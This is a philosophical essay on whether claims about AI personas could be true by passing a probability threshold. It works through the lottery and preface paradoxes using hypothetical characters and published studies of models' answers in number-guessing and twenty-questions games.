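# Probability thresholds for truth about AI personas, and the lottery paradox

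## What would it mean for a claim about an AI persona to be true because it is probable?

An AI persona is the character that a language model presents in conversation, such as a named assistant like Claude, a companion in a chat app, or a historical figure who answers a pupil's questions. People often make claims about personas, for example that an assistant is patient, or that a companion grew up by the sea and hates olives. Developers have written down the answers for a few of these claims, but most have no written answer, and the model may answer differently when someone runs it again.

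One proposal is that a claim about a persona is true when the model makes it probable enough, for example at least 90% probable. This runs into the lottery paradox, in which each claim in a set is highly probable but the claims cannot all be true. Before discussing the paradox, we need to state the proposal precisely, because "the model makes it probable" can mean at least four different things.

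### How a persona comes to have a home town

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce text, a program draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the question of who directed *Fight Club*. The first draw may give "David", and the next may then give "Fincher". A sample is one complete run from a given starting text. Two samples from the same starting text can diverge at any draw.

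A developer might write only one line about a companion character called Odile, saying that she is a retired harbour pilot who loves novels. When a user asks where she grew up, no file contains the answer. Before a reply is sampled, there are only the network's probabilities for different towns, perhaps 30% for "Brest", 25% for "Marseille" and the rest for others. If "Brest" is sampled, it becomes part of the text that shapes every later draw, so Odile will mostly continue to say she is from Brest.

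Commercial assistants also invent details of this kind. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Presumably no one had specified that the character wore a blazer.

### Many characters at once

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that the model "generates a distribution of characters" and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They contrast the model in this respect with an actor, who settles on a role in advance. They say the characters that fit the text so far exist in superposition, a term from physics that they use to mean a probability distribution over all possible characters.

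Their illustration is the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes/no questions about it. A human player would pick an object and stick to it. On their account, the chatbot picks no object. It generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, and each answer rules out some of the objects that were still possible. When the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. If the user then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. This could not happen if the chatbot had picked one object at the start and stuck to it.

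Shanahan and colleagues note an exception. A system can write its choice down in a hidden monologue, and then there is an object because the text contains it. Experiments on such hidden choices bear on how far the picture fits real models. If it fits, then before anyone asks, Odile's home town is like the object in the game. We can't find out the truth about it by asking once, because asking again may produce a different town with an equal claim to be the answer.

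Shanahan and colleagues were writing about the base model, the network trained only to predict text. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to finished assistants. In their persona selection model, the first stage of training teaches the network a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the assistant in a dialogue might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Later training works like evidence. When developers train the network to give output y to input x, hypotheses that predict this response gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, narrower than before, and the conversation narrows it further. Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the assistant is a single, coherent persona across contexts.

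*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives a more mathematical version, treating the next turn in a dialogue as drawn from a mixture over unobserved author states. In that paper, a long narrative backstory in the prompt keeps the model close to a single speaker. A novel-length biography of Odile would keep the model close to her, though a biography of any length leaves some questions open.

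### The threshold account

If the model supplies a distribution over characters, there is an obvious way to get from it to claims. Write c for the text so far, including whatever the developer wrote about the persona, and k for a possible character. The probability of a claim A is then the total weight of the characters of whom A holds:

$$P(A \mid c) = \sum_{k \,:\, A \text{ holds of } k} P(k \mid c)$$

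The threshold account adds a pass mark t:

$$A \text{ is true of the persona at } c \iff P(A \mid c) \geq t, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < t < 1$$

A claim is false when the probability of its negation reaches the threshold, and unsettled when neither the claim nor its negation is probable enough. The threshold has to be above one half, since otherwise a claim and its negation could both be true. Truth is relative to the context c, so "Odile grew up in Brest" can be unsettled at the start of a conversation and true ten minutes later.

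The threshold t is set below 1 because the lottery normally leaves some weight on almost every token, so a model run often enough will eventually produce an Odile who has never seen a ship. If truth required agreement across every possible sample, hardly anything would be true of any persona. Researchers who measure what models favour already allow for some variation between replies. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked three commercial assistants for recommendations 207 times. Averaged over all the topics, the share of replies that included an assistant's favourite ranged from 70.3% for DeepSeek to 75.9% for GPT, and the paper calls these preferences stable. They would meet a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.9.

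A second attraction is that anyone with access to the model can estimate the probabilities by running it repeatedly. To measure behavioural traits, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) took 20 samples for each of a set of scenarios and counted the share that recommended the action typical of the trait. Finding the most probable outcome may not take many runs. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, tested nine openly available models on choices of flights, restaurants and consumer products, and the most probable outcomes stabilised quickly under repeated sampling. The same study found little agreement between models, even about the most probable outcome. So the threshold account implies that if a developer moves Odile from one model to another, many truths about her may change even though her description stays the same.

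The account also leaves evenly balanced questions open. If half the samples have Odile drinking tea and half coffee, neither claim passes the threshold, which seems right when nothing about the character favours either drink. A rule that took the most probable answer as the truth would have to choose whichever drink appeared slightly more often.

The probabilities depend on both the network and how the program samples words from its output. A setting called temperature, for example, concentrates probability on the likeliest words or spreads it more evenly. Suppose a claim depends on one draw between two words, with odds of 4 to 1 in its favor at temperature 1, a probability of 0.8. At temperature 0.5 the odds are squared to 16 to 1, and the probability rises to about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.9, changing the temperature moves the claim from unsettled to true. A defender of the account has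 to specify which settings count, and the natural choice is the settings under which the public meets the persona.

### Four things the probability could be

The formula above gives what we can call the description probability of a claim, which is the share of sampled full descriptions of the persona in which the claim holds. To estimate it, we can have the model write a full description of Odile many times and count how often the claim holds. Every claim's probability comes from the same set of descriptions, so the probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability. For instance, a claim can't be less probable than its conjunction with another claim.

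A quicker method is to ask the model. The answer probability of a claim is the chance that the model says yes when asked about only that claim in a fresh copy of the conversation. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) base a theory of belief on a similar quantity. A model "minimally assents" to a proposition when it is sufficiently likely to continue with "yes" after being asked whether the proposition is the case. Their graded measure is the total probability of all the ways of assenting, divided by the total probability of all the ways of assenting or dissenting.

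The answer probability and the description probability can differ for several reasons. If Odile were vain about her age, most descriptions would give it as 71, but she would usually answer 60. Hofweber and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own measure, which captures only revealed belief and fails for a model that has learned to lie. The form of the question can also affect the answer. Marks and colleagues describe a small Claude model that was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its preliminary reasoning, and then began its reply with "No". They attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on yes/no questions about simple arithmetic. A bias like that would lower the answer probability of a claim about Odile without changing the descriptions of her. And since each question goes to a fresh copy, the answers can contradict each other. A model that is inclined to agree might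 say yes to "Do you have a sister?" in one copy and yes to "Are you an only child?" in another.

Experimenters already distinguish between different ways of questioning a model. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on controversial statements in two formats, with and without instructions to adopt a liberal or conservative persona. In one format, the model replied freely ten times per statement, and a second model rated each reply as affirming, ambivalent or denying. In the other, it had to answer yes or no, once per statement. The study collected the two sets of responses separately and reported them side by side. Neither format yields a description probability, because both include the statement in the prompt.

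The probability could also be the model's own confidence in a claim about the outside world, if it has any. Keeling and Street distinguish three ways researchers try to measure such credences: asking the model for a percentage, counting how often it repeats an answer, and reading off the probability of "True" after a statement. If a model asked who directed a film answers "David Fincher" in 40 of 100 trials, researchers usually infer that it is about 40% confident that he did. Keeling and Street doubt that any of these methods reliably tracks credences, even supposing that models have them.

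The counting method resembles the procedure for personas, but the number means something different. *Fight Club* had a director before anyone asked, so a model that names him in only 40% of samples is unsure of a fact it ought to know. When 40 of 100 samples put Odile's childhood in Brest, there is no earlier fact for the model to be unsure about. Some of Keeling and Street's scepticism therefore doesn't apply to the description probability, which is defined as a share of samples, not as a measure of a hidden state behind them. A persona can also be consistently wrong about the world. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, with 38 states in the Union. A high probability for that answer is good evidence about the character, but poor evidence that the network contains no record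 of the other twelve states.

The last probability is the observer's credence, which is how sure a person is of a claim about the persona, given what that person has seen. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an observer's credence from that of the person observed, using a case in which people watch a player search boxes for keys. The player gives some probability to a key being in box 1, and the watcher gives some probability to the statement that the player believes this. The two numbers can be far apart, and so can their counterparts for Odile. Suppose the true description probability of "she has a sister" is 0.85 and the pass mark is 0.9. An observer who takes 20 samples will find the sister in 18 or more of them about 40% of the time, and may conclude that the claim is true when it is unsettled by the account's own standard. More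 samples would reduce the observer's uncertainty but would not change the 0.85.

Of the four, the description probability fits the threshold account best, because it comes from a single distribution over whole characters, which is what the idea of superposition provides. The answer probability is easier to measure and closer to what a user sees, and the account could use it instead. The other two are about the world and the observer, not the persona.

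### Descriptions that leave the matter out

Real descriptions are short and leave many facts out. Suppose that of 1,000 descriptions of Odile, 300 say she has a sister, 20 say she has none, and 680 don't mention sisters. The probability that she has a sister is 0.30 if we count all 1,000 descriptions, but 0.94 if we count only the 320 that mention sisters. With a threshold of 0.9, the claim that she has a sister is true only by the second calculation.

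In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) face the same decision about models' beliefs. They use a model's internal activity to measure how far it treats a statement as true, false or neither. To estimate whether a belief holds up given some further statement, their main method counts the weight on "neither" against the belief. A secondary method leaves that weight out and rescales the rest. Hofweber and colleagues also rescale, because they think an evasive reply is no evidence of how strongly the model believes the proposition.

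Rescaling looks too generous for personas. If two thirds of the descriptions don't say whether Odile has a sister, then the question is to that extent open, and the threshold account was meant to preserve that openness. But counting every omission against a claim is also a mistake, since hardly any description will mention that Odile has lungs. We have to count what a description implies as well as what it states, and people will disagree about what it implies.

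The cleaner remedy is to make each description complete relative to a fixed list of questions, by having the model answer the whole list within a single sample. Each sample is then a completed questionnaire about one version of Odile. This forces the model to answer questions that a looser description would have left open. The harm is limited, because an arbitrary answer to a question with two options will tend to vary from sample to sample and so fall short of the threshold. The results also depend on the list, since an early answer about a childhood in Brest will influence a later one about favourite novels.

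### Does anyone hold this view?

No author seems to have defended the threshold account for personas in exactly this form, though it is a natural reading of several published ideas taken together. Shanahan and colleagues supply the distribution over characters, and Shanahan (2025) repeats it in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, but neither work adds a probability threshold for truth, and neither do Marks and colleagues. Published accounts also disagree about what a persona is. Shanahan lets "I" refer sometimes to the underlying model and sometimes to a single conversation, while *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) locates the character in the interplay between user and model.

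Work on belief often uses probability thresholds. According to the Lockean thesis, to believe something is to give it a high enough probability. Dies and colleagues apply this thesis to language models, and the "sufficiently high" probability of a yes in Hofweber and colleagues comes close to it. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, fitted thresholds to human judgements. Participants watched a player hunt for keys in a maze and rated sentences about what the player thought. In the resulting model, the threshold is 0.75 for "believes", 0.95 for "certain" and 0.20 for "might". The model's ratings correlated highly with the participants' ratings, which is decent evidence that people use "believes" as if it had a probability threshold.

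It is weaker evidence about truth. A player who believes with probability 0.75 that the key is in box 1 can be mistaken, because the key is in some box whatever the player thinks. A threshold for belief therefore does not have to determine where the key is. In the threshold account of personas, the probability does have to determine whether a claim is true, since for most questions about Odile nothing else could make an answer true or false.

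## How can every claim pass the threshold while their conjunction fails?

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg published a puzzle about lotteries that is a problem for any rule that accepts claims once they are probable enough. Makinson (2012) recalls in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* that the puzzle first appeared in the middle of a book with no index.

The lottery has a million tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999, so we should accept that it will lose if we ever accept claims that are less than certain. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket. Most people also grant that if two claims are acceptable, so is the claim that joins them with "and". If we apply this principle repeatedly, we end up accepting that no ticket will win, although we know that one will.

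Kyburg concluded that we have to give up, or at least qualify, the principle that if we accept each of several claims, we should also accept their conjunction. He jokingly called the insistence on applying it everywhere "conjunctivitis". He objected to the alternative of accepting only what is certain, because it would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

### The Lockean thesis and its rivals

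The puzzle bears most directly on the Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named after some remarks by John Locke. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, separates it from a neighbouring view about what belief is, namely that believing something just means being sufficiently confident of it. Strictly speaking, the Lockean thesis is about rationality. It holds that believing a claim is rational if and only if it is rational to be sufficiently confident of it. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) defines the resulting set of beliefs as

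$$\mathcal{B}_{\lambda,P} = \{\varphi : P(\varphi) \geq \lambda\}$$

where P gives the agent's probabilities and λ is the threshold. The threshold account of personas picks out truths in the same way, with description probability in place of confidence.

Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, describes the lottery paradox as a clash between the Lockean thesis and two other principles. One is that if it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction. The other is that it is never rational to believe an explicit contradiction. Very few philosophers want to give up the ban on contradictions, so most of the dispute is about whether to change the Lockean thesis or the conjunction principle. Douven sees no prospect of consensus.

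### The author who expects mistakes

David Makinson found a related puzzle as a graduate student, without knowing of Kyburg's. He was reading a mathematics textbook by R. L. Wilder, who thanked his colleagues in the preface and added that the book's errors were not their fault. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, takes such admissions to be sincere. An author believes each statement in the book, or they wouldn't have written it. But readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. If the statements are s₁ to sₙ, the author believes all of these:

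$$s_1, \; s_2, \; \dots, \; s_n, \; \neg(s_1 \wedge s_2 \wedge \dots \wedge s_n)$$

These beliefs can't all be true, and the author knows this, yet the author seems perfectly reasonable.

Makinson tentatively replied that each belief is rational but the set is not. He admitted the unwelcome consequence that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs would have to change some of them, even though nothing is wrong with any one of them.

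The statements in a book could all be true, but the claims that each ticket in a lottery will lose can't all be true if one ticket has to win. We can call a set of very probable claims a lottery case if they cannot all be true together and a preface case if they could be but probably are not, and claims about personas can form either kind.

### Mira's twenty home towns

Suppose a developer creates a companion character called Mira and doesn't say where she is from. When the model writes full descriptions of her, it gives her one of 20 home towns, each equally often. The threshold for truth is 0.9.

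"Mira is not from town 1" holds in 19 of every 20 descriptions. Its description probability is 0.95, so it is true. The corresponding claims about the other 19 towns are true for the same reason. "Mira is from one of the 20 towns" is also true, because it holds in every description. These 21 true claims cannot all hold together. They form a minimally inconsistent set, meaning that removing any one of them removes the contradiction. Without "Mira is not from town 7", for example, she could be from town 7.

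The conjunction fails well before it covers all 20 towns. "Mira is from neither town 1 nor town 2" has a probability of 0.90 and just passes. Adding town 3 lowers the probability to 0.85, so the conjunction no longer counts as true. With 18 towns the probability is 0.10, so the opposite claim, that Mira is from one of those 18 towns, reaches 0.90 and counts as true.

This result is awkward for an account that was supposed to leave unsettled questions open. It does so when the probability is split evenly between two answers. But with 20 equally likely towns, it makes every possible answer false while making it true that one of them is right. The problem doesn't arise for Odile, because 30% of her descriptions put her childhood in Brest. "Odile is not from Brest" therefore has a probability of only 0.7, which is too low to count as true.

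A user could remove the contradiction by asking Mira where she is from, since her answer would shape later descriptions. But the threshold account is also supposed to cover what is true of her before anyone asks.

We can set the argument about Mira beside the one about belief, using a slightly simplified version of the premises that Silva lists:

| Premise | Belief about a lottery | Truth about Mira |
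|---|---|---|
| Chance | Each ticket very probably loses. | Each "Mira is not from town i" has a description probability of 0.95. |
| Confidence | Someone who knows the chances should be just as confident that each ticket will lose. | (none needed) |
| Threshold | Being confident enough makes belief rational. | Being probable enough makes a claim true. |
| Conjunction closure | If it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe their conjunction. | If each of several claims is true, so is their conjunction. |
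| A winner | It is rational to believe that one ticket will win. | It is true that Mira is from one of the 20 towns. |
| No contradictions | It is never rational to believe both a claim and its negation. | A claim and its negation are never both true. |

The argument about truth needs one fewer premise than the argument about belief, which must link the chance that a ticket will lose to how confident a person should be that it will. Mira's case needs no such link because the threshold applies directly to the description probability.

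This also rules out a popular response to the lottery paradox. In a chapter of the volume that Douven edited, Dana Nelkin argues that it is never rational to believe something solely because it is statistically probable. She can rationally believe that she will be in Munich next month, because she remembers her plans and has seen her flight receipt. It is more probable that her lottery ticket will lose, but she should not believe that it will, because her only grounds would be statistical. A defender of the threshold account can't make the same argument about Mira's home town, because on that account the statistics themselves make a claim about Mira true, rather than being evidence for some further fact about her.

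### Forty-five traits

Mira's descriptions can also produce a preface case. Suppose each trait on a long list, such as being patient, generous or fond of dogs, is true of her in 95% of the descriptions. Suppose also that the traits are independent, so whether a description gives her one trait doesn't affect the probability that it gives her another. We can then find the probability of a conjunction by multiplying the probabilities of its parts.

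"Mira is patient and generous" has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so it passes. Adding a fondness for dogs lowers the probability to about 0.857, so the conjunction of all three is unsettled, although each trait is true of her. With 14 or more traits, the conjunction is more likely to fail than to hold. With 45, its probability is about 0.099, so its denial, "Mira lacks at least one of these 45 traits", has a probability of about 0.901 and is true.

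At that point Mira resembles the author in Makinson's preface. Each of the 45 traits is true of her, and it is also true that she lacks at least one of them. The 45 claims are consistent with each other, since about one description in ten gives her all 45 traits, but adding the claim that she lacks at least one makes the set contradictory.

The two cases challenge different halves of the threshold account, much as Silva says the two paradoxes do for the Lockean thesis. The lottery case relies on the half that makes a claim true if it is probable enough, because that half makes all the claims about towns true. The preface case can also challenge the other half, which makes a claim true *only* if it is probable enough. If all 45 traits are true of Mira, conjunction closure makes it true that she has all of them. The account then requires that claim to have a probability of at least 0.9, but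 its probability is below 0.1. Giving up the first half would not remove this conflict if something else made the 45 traits true.

### How far can a conjunction fall?

The claims need not be independent. A claim's shortfall is the share of descriptions in which it fails, so a claim with a probability of 0.95 has a shortfall of 0.05. A conjunction fails only in descriptions where at least one of its parts fails. The share of such descriptions is greatest when no two parts fail together, and then it equals the sum of the parts' shortfalls. The conjunction's probability is therefore at least 1 minus that sum.

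There is also an upper limit. A conjunction holds only in descriptions where all its parts hold, so it can't be more probable than the least probable part. Together, the limits are

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - P(A_i)\big)\Big) \;\leq\; P(A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \;\leq\; \min_i P(A_i)$$

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) illustrates this with two broken matches in a matchbox. If the box is 1 unit long and the matches are 0.9 and 0.8 units long, then laid lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7 and can overlap by at most 0.8, the length of the shorter match. If the box represents all the descriptions of Mira and each match represents those in which she has a certain trait, the overlap represents those in which she has both traits.

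In Makinson's exact equation for two claims, the shortfall of "A and B" equals the shortfall of A plus the shortfall of B, minus the probability that both fail. For given shortfalls of A and B, the more likely the two are to fail together, the more probable their conjunction is.

How often traits fail together depends on how the model writes. Suppose that in 5% of samples the model writes a different character with none of Mira's traits, and that in the other 95% she has all of them. Each trait then has a probability of 0.95, and so does the conjunction of all 45. Now suppose that every description gives Mira exactly one flaw, chosen evenly from a list of 20, such as impatience or meanness. Each of the 20 corresponding virtues still has a probability of 0.95, but no description gives her all of them, so their conjunction has a probability of 0, like that of the claims about her home town.

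Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, prove a more general result about the lower limit. If an argument needs all of its premises, and only their probabilities are known, the conclusion's shortfall from 1 can be as large as the sum of the premises' shortfalls. When each premise has a probability of 0.95, the conclusion's probability can be as low as zero with 20 premises.

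We can also mix the two patterns. Suppose the model slips into the different character in 2.5% of samples, and in the rest Mira's traits fail independently, just often enough to keep each trait's overall probability at 0.95. The table gives the probability that she has all the traits on a list, rounded to two decimal places.

| Number of traits | Lowest possible | Independent | Some failures shared | Highest possible |
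|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The conjunction of two traits passes the threshold whatever their correlation. The conjunction of three fails if the traits are independent but just passes, at 0.902, if some of their failures are shared. With those shared failures, the denial of the whole list becomes true at 88 traits, rather than at 45 as it does when the traits are independent. So we have to count how often the traits occur together to tell which conjunctions are true of Mira, because their separate probabilities aren't enough.

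We can also use the lower limit to work out when joining claims is safe. Makinson compares conjunction to compressing a digital image, which loses a little quality each time but does no great harm if the image started sharp. If ten claims about Mira each have a probability of 0.99, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.90. To guarantee the same for 45 equally probable claims, each would need a probability of about 0.998.

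### Other conclusions that fail

If one claim follows from another, it holds in every description where the other holds, so it is at least as probable. If "Mira is a cellist" passes the threshold, then "Mira is a musician" does too. But a conclusion that depends on several claims can fall below the threshold even when each of those claims passes.

In Edgington's example, a student reads that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture, learns that Bright won't, infers that Dullard will, and goes to the pub. We can reason the same way about Mira. Suppose 85% of her descriptions say she plays only the cello, 8% only the viola, and 7% neither. "Mira plays the cello or the viola" then has a probability of 0.93, and "Mira does not play the viola" has a probability of 0.92. Both pass the threshold, so both are true. Together they entail that she plays the cello, but that claim has a probability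 of only 0.85, so it is unsettled.

So the threshold account can fail in three ways. The conjunction of several truths may not be true even though they are consistent, as with Mira's first three traits. A set of truths may be inconsistent, as with her home towns. A conclusion that follows from several truths may not be true, as with the cello.

A contradiction is the hardest of these to produce because the claims' shortfalls must add up to at least 1. With a threshold of 0.9, that takes at least ten claims, whereas the cello example took only two. Whenever a conclusion fails in this way, the conjunction of its premises fails too, because anything that follows from a passing conjunction also passes.

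Some useful conclusions can still pass the threshold when the conjunction fails. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. Given the usual mistakes in such surveys, it would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, but it seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are. Similarly, if Mira's 45 traits are independent, "Mira has at least 41 of these traits" has a probability of about 0.93 and is true. That probability depends on how the missing traits are distributed across her descriptions. If 45% of the descriptions lacked five traits each and the rest lacked none, every trait could still have a probability of 0.95, but "at least 41" would have a probability of only 0.55.

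Contradictory truths about Mira do not make it true that she is a lighthouse, even though anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. No description makes her a lighthouse, and the threshold account does not make a claim true merely because it follows from several truths taken together. As a result, we can no longer rely on ordinary arguments with more than one premise when we reason about her.

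### Why is this harder to accept for truth than for belief?

Conjunction closure might fail for belief because each belief carries some risk of error, and someone who joins many beliefs takes on all those risks at once. In Silva's example, 12 independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, but their conjunction has a probability of about 0.28. It is hard to see how believing something so much more likely to be false than true could be rational. Edgington points out that this also explains why joining just two nearly certain claims usually adds little risk.

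Accumulating risk of error can't explain this failure for truth about a persona. Suppose "Mira is patient" has a probability of 0.95, which meets the threshold. On the threshold account, the claim is then true, because meeting the threshold is all that truth requires. It carries no 5% risk of being false that could add up when we join it to other truths.

Someone who writes a fallible book has at least one false belief, but the world the book describes contains no contradiction. The logician John Venn discussed a similar case in 1876, before Kyburg, in which exactly one of many possibilities is true. Makinson reports that Venn thought we should disbelieve each possibility while admitting that one of them is true. This makes sense for a lottery, because one ticket will win and we don't know which. But before anyone asks Mira where she is from, there may be no right answer for us to be ignorant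 of.

The meaning of "and" also seems to make "Mira is patient and generous" true exactly when "Mira is patient" and "Mira is generous" are both true. This is the rule in the standard truth table for "and". If someone agreed that Mira is patient, that she is generous and that she is fond of dogs, but refused to agree that she is all three, we would suspect that they had misunderstood "and".

Makinson's reply to his own paradox does not help here either. He could say that each of the author's beliefs is rational while the set is not, just as a person might be able to afford each item in a shop but not all of them. Truth doesn't seem to work like this, because a set of claims being true just means that each claim in it is true.

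In 2012 Makinson suggested that people may tolerate an inconsistency among their beliefs when it involves many claims and would be hard to remove. He observed that Kyburg's example is convincing with a million tickets and much less so with a dozen. These are good reasons for a person with limited time to leave their beliefs as they are, but not for thinking that 21 contradictory claims about Mira are all true.

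The problem is even clearer if we describe Mira without using the word "true". If it is true that Mira is not from town 1, we should be willing to say that she is not from town 1. A biographer who followed this rule would write that she is from one of the 20 towns, then add 20 sentences, each saying that she is not from a different one of them. No possible person fits that biography. Each of the model's own descriptions of Mira agrees with 20 of the 21 sentences and contradicts the other.

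The threshold account requires us to give up the rule for "and" because it counts each improbable answer as false. A defender might reply that we already accept something odd about "or" in fiction, since a novel can make it true that its heroine has some blood type without making it true that she has any particular one. But the novel leaves each blood type open rather than making each one false, so we can keep the rule for "and" in fiction.

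The closest precedent for a threshold on truth comes from work on vague words. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis considers Fred, who is borderline bald. Whether "Fred is bald" is true depends on where we draw the line, and we could reasonably draw it in many places. Lewis thinks we can treat a sentence as simply true if it is true wherever we could reasonably draw the line. If it is true over a large enough part of that range, he calls it "true enough", and we treat it more or less as if it were true. He notes that this sometimes leads to paradox, because a valid argument can have premises that are each true enough and a conclusion that is not.

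Lewis can accept this because whether a claim is true enough depends mainly on what we are willing to assert, which varies with the conversation. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for some purposes but not for others. A defender of the threshold account could similarly say that the claims about Mira's home town are only true enough. But the defender would then have to explain what makes a claim about her simply true. The explanation can't be that the claim holds in every description the model could produce, since the threshold was set below 1 to avoid requiring that.

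## Do real models produce such failures?

We chose Mira's 20 equally likely home towns and 45 independent traits to keep the arithmetic simple. In real models, the possible answers may not be equally likely and the traits may not be independent. The best evidence on lottery cases comes from guessing games, such as the game of 20 questions that Shanahan and colleagues describe. The number or word the model claims to have picked is like Mira's home town before anyone asks about it.

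### Ten numbers and ten denials

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) played a game of this kind with 17 models. The user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. The researchers write the model's reply, which says it has done so. The user then asks one yes/no question, such as whether the number is 7. The researchers asked about each of the ten numbers 200 times, each time in a fresh copy of the conversation. In effect, they measured how likely the model was to say yes to each of ten claims, exactly one of which should be true.

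Suppose a player picks the number x with probability pₓ before hearing the question, and then answers honestly. The player says yes to "Is it i?" only after picking i, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = 1$$

Favourite numbers make no difference to the total. A player who picks 7 nine times out of ten will say yes to 7 in 90% of games and to the other nine numbers in 10% of games between them. The models' totals were often nowhere near 1:

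| Model | Sum of the ten yes-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 and November 2024), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.005 |
| o4-mini | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.045 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

The table omits o1-mini, whose published total is −0.005. That must be a misprint, since probabilities can't add up to a negative number.

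A total of 0 means the model never said yes in 2,000 answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that such models are responding to how often a guess succeeds. Only one guess in ten would be right, so "no" is the reply most likely to be correct for each question. A model that always gives the most likely reply will therefore deny all ten numbers, which would be a small instance of the lottery paradox.

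The explanation fits some of their other results. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the total fell from 1.085 for ten numbers to 0.08 for 20 and 0 for 30. But the explanation fits the smallest ranges badly. With only 1 and 2 to choose from, a guess would be right half the time, yet the total was again 0. With three numbers, it was 2.18. A general bias towards "no", like the one Marks and colleagues described for simple sums, could explain the zeros but not the 2.18.

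### Why the threshold is not to blame

If we count "no" to "Is it 7?" as agreement that the number is not 7, each model gives us ten denials to compare with a threshold. In any single distribution over the ten numbers, the probabilities add up to 1, so at least one number has a probability of 0.1 or more. Its denial then has a probability of 0.9 or less, so the ten denials can't all count as true with a threshold of 0.95.

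All the denials pass for at least ten of the 17 models, because those models' yes-probabilities add up to less than 0.05. For the seven models whose total is 0, the denials would pass even if we required all 2,000 answers to agree.

This failure differs from the one with Mira's towns, where the probabilities are consistent and only the threshold produces the contradiction. In the number game, no single probability distribution could produce the answers, so they conflict before we apply any threshold, and a stricter threshold can't fix that.

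The opposite conflict also occurs. When the yes-probabilities for three numbers add up to 2.18, at least two of them must be above 0.55. With a threshold of 0.55, it would be true that the secret number is one of these numbers and also true that it is another. A threshold above one half is meant to prevent this, and it does when the probabilities come from one distribution.

A defender of the threshold account can reply well by using description probabilities. If we ask the model to name its number, each sample contains one number, so the shares must add up to 1. The number game is therefore a strong objection to basing truth on separate yes/no answers, but not to the threshold account as a whole.

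It also contains a milder failure that does involve the threshold. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The other seven numbers each got 5.5% or less. The ten rates add up to 1.085, which is within sampling error of 1, so we can rescale them and treat them as one distribution. With a threshold of 0.9, it is then true for each of those seven numbers that the secret number is not that number. But the claim that the secret number is none of the seven has a probability of only about 0.86, so it is unsettled and conjunction closure fails. There is no contradiction, because 7 is too probable for "the secret number is not 7" to be true.

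### Contradictions within one conversation

In the number game, the conflicting answers are in separate copies, so no user would see them side by side. Huang and colleagues also tested how long a model stays consistent in a single conversation. In their yes-no game, the model claims to have picked an object and then answers up to 250 random comparisons, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. The game ends when none of the 60 objects on the researchers' list fits all the answers.

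GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o reached the end in 13.5% of games, and its contradictions came after about 75 questions on average. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a stored object. When they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings of size, weight and so on, GPT-4o still failed in 72.5% of games. Many of the contradictions must therefore come from mistakes in the comparisons.

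A companion app could have the same problem. If Mira tells a user that she is an only child and later mentions a brother, the only characters that fit the conversation are ones who lied, misspoke or meant something unusual. The threshold account can still assign probabilities to claims about her, but they depend on how likely each of these explanations is under the model.

### Newer models and written choices

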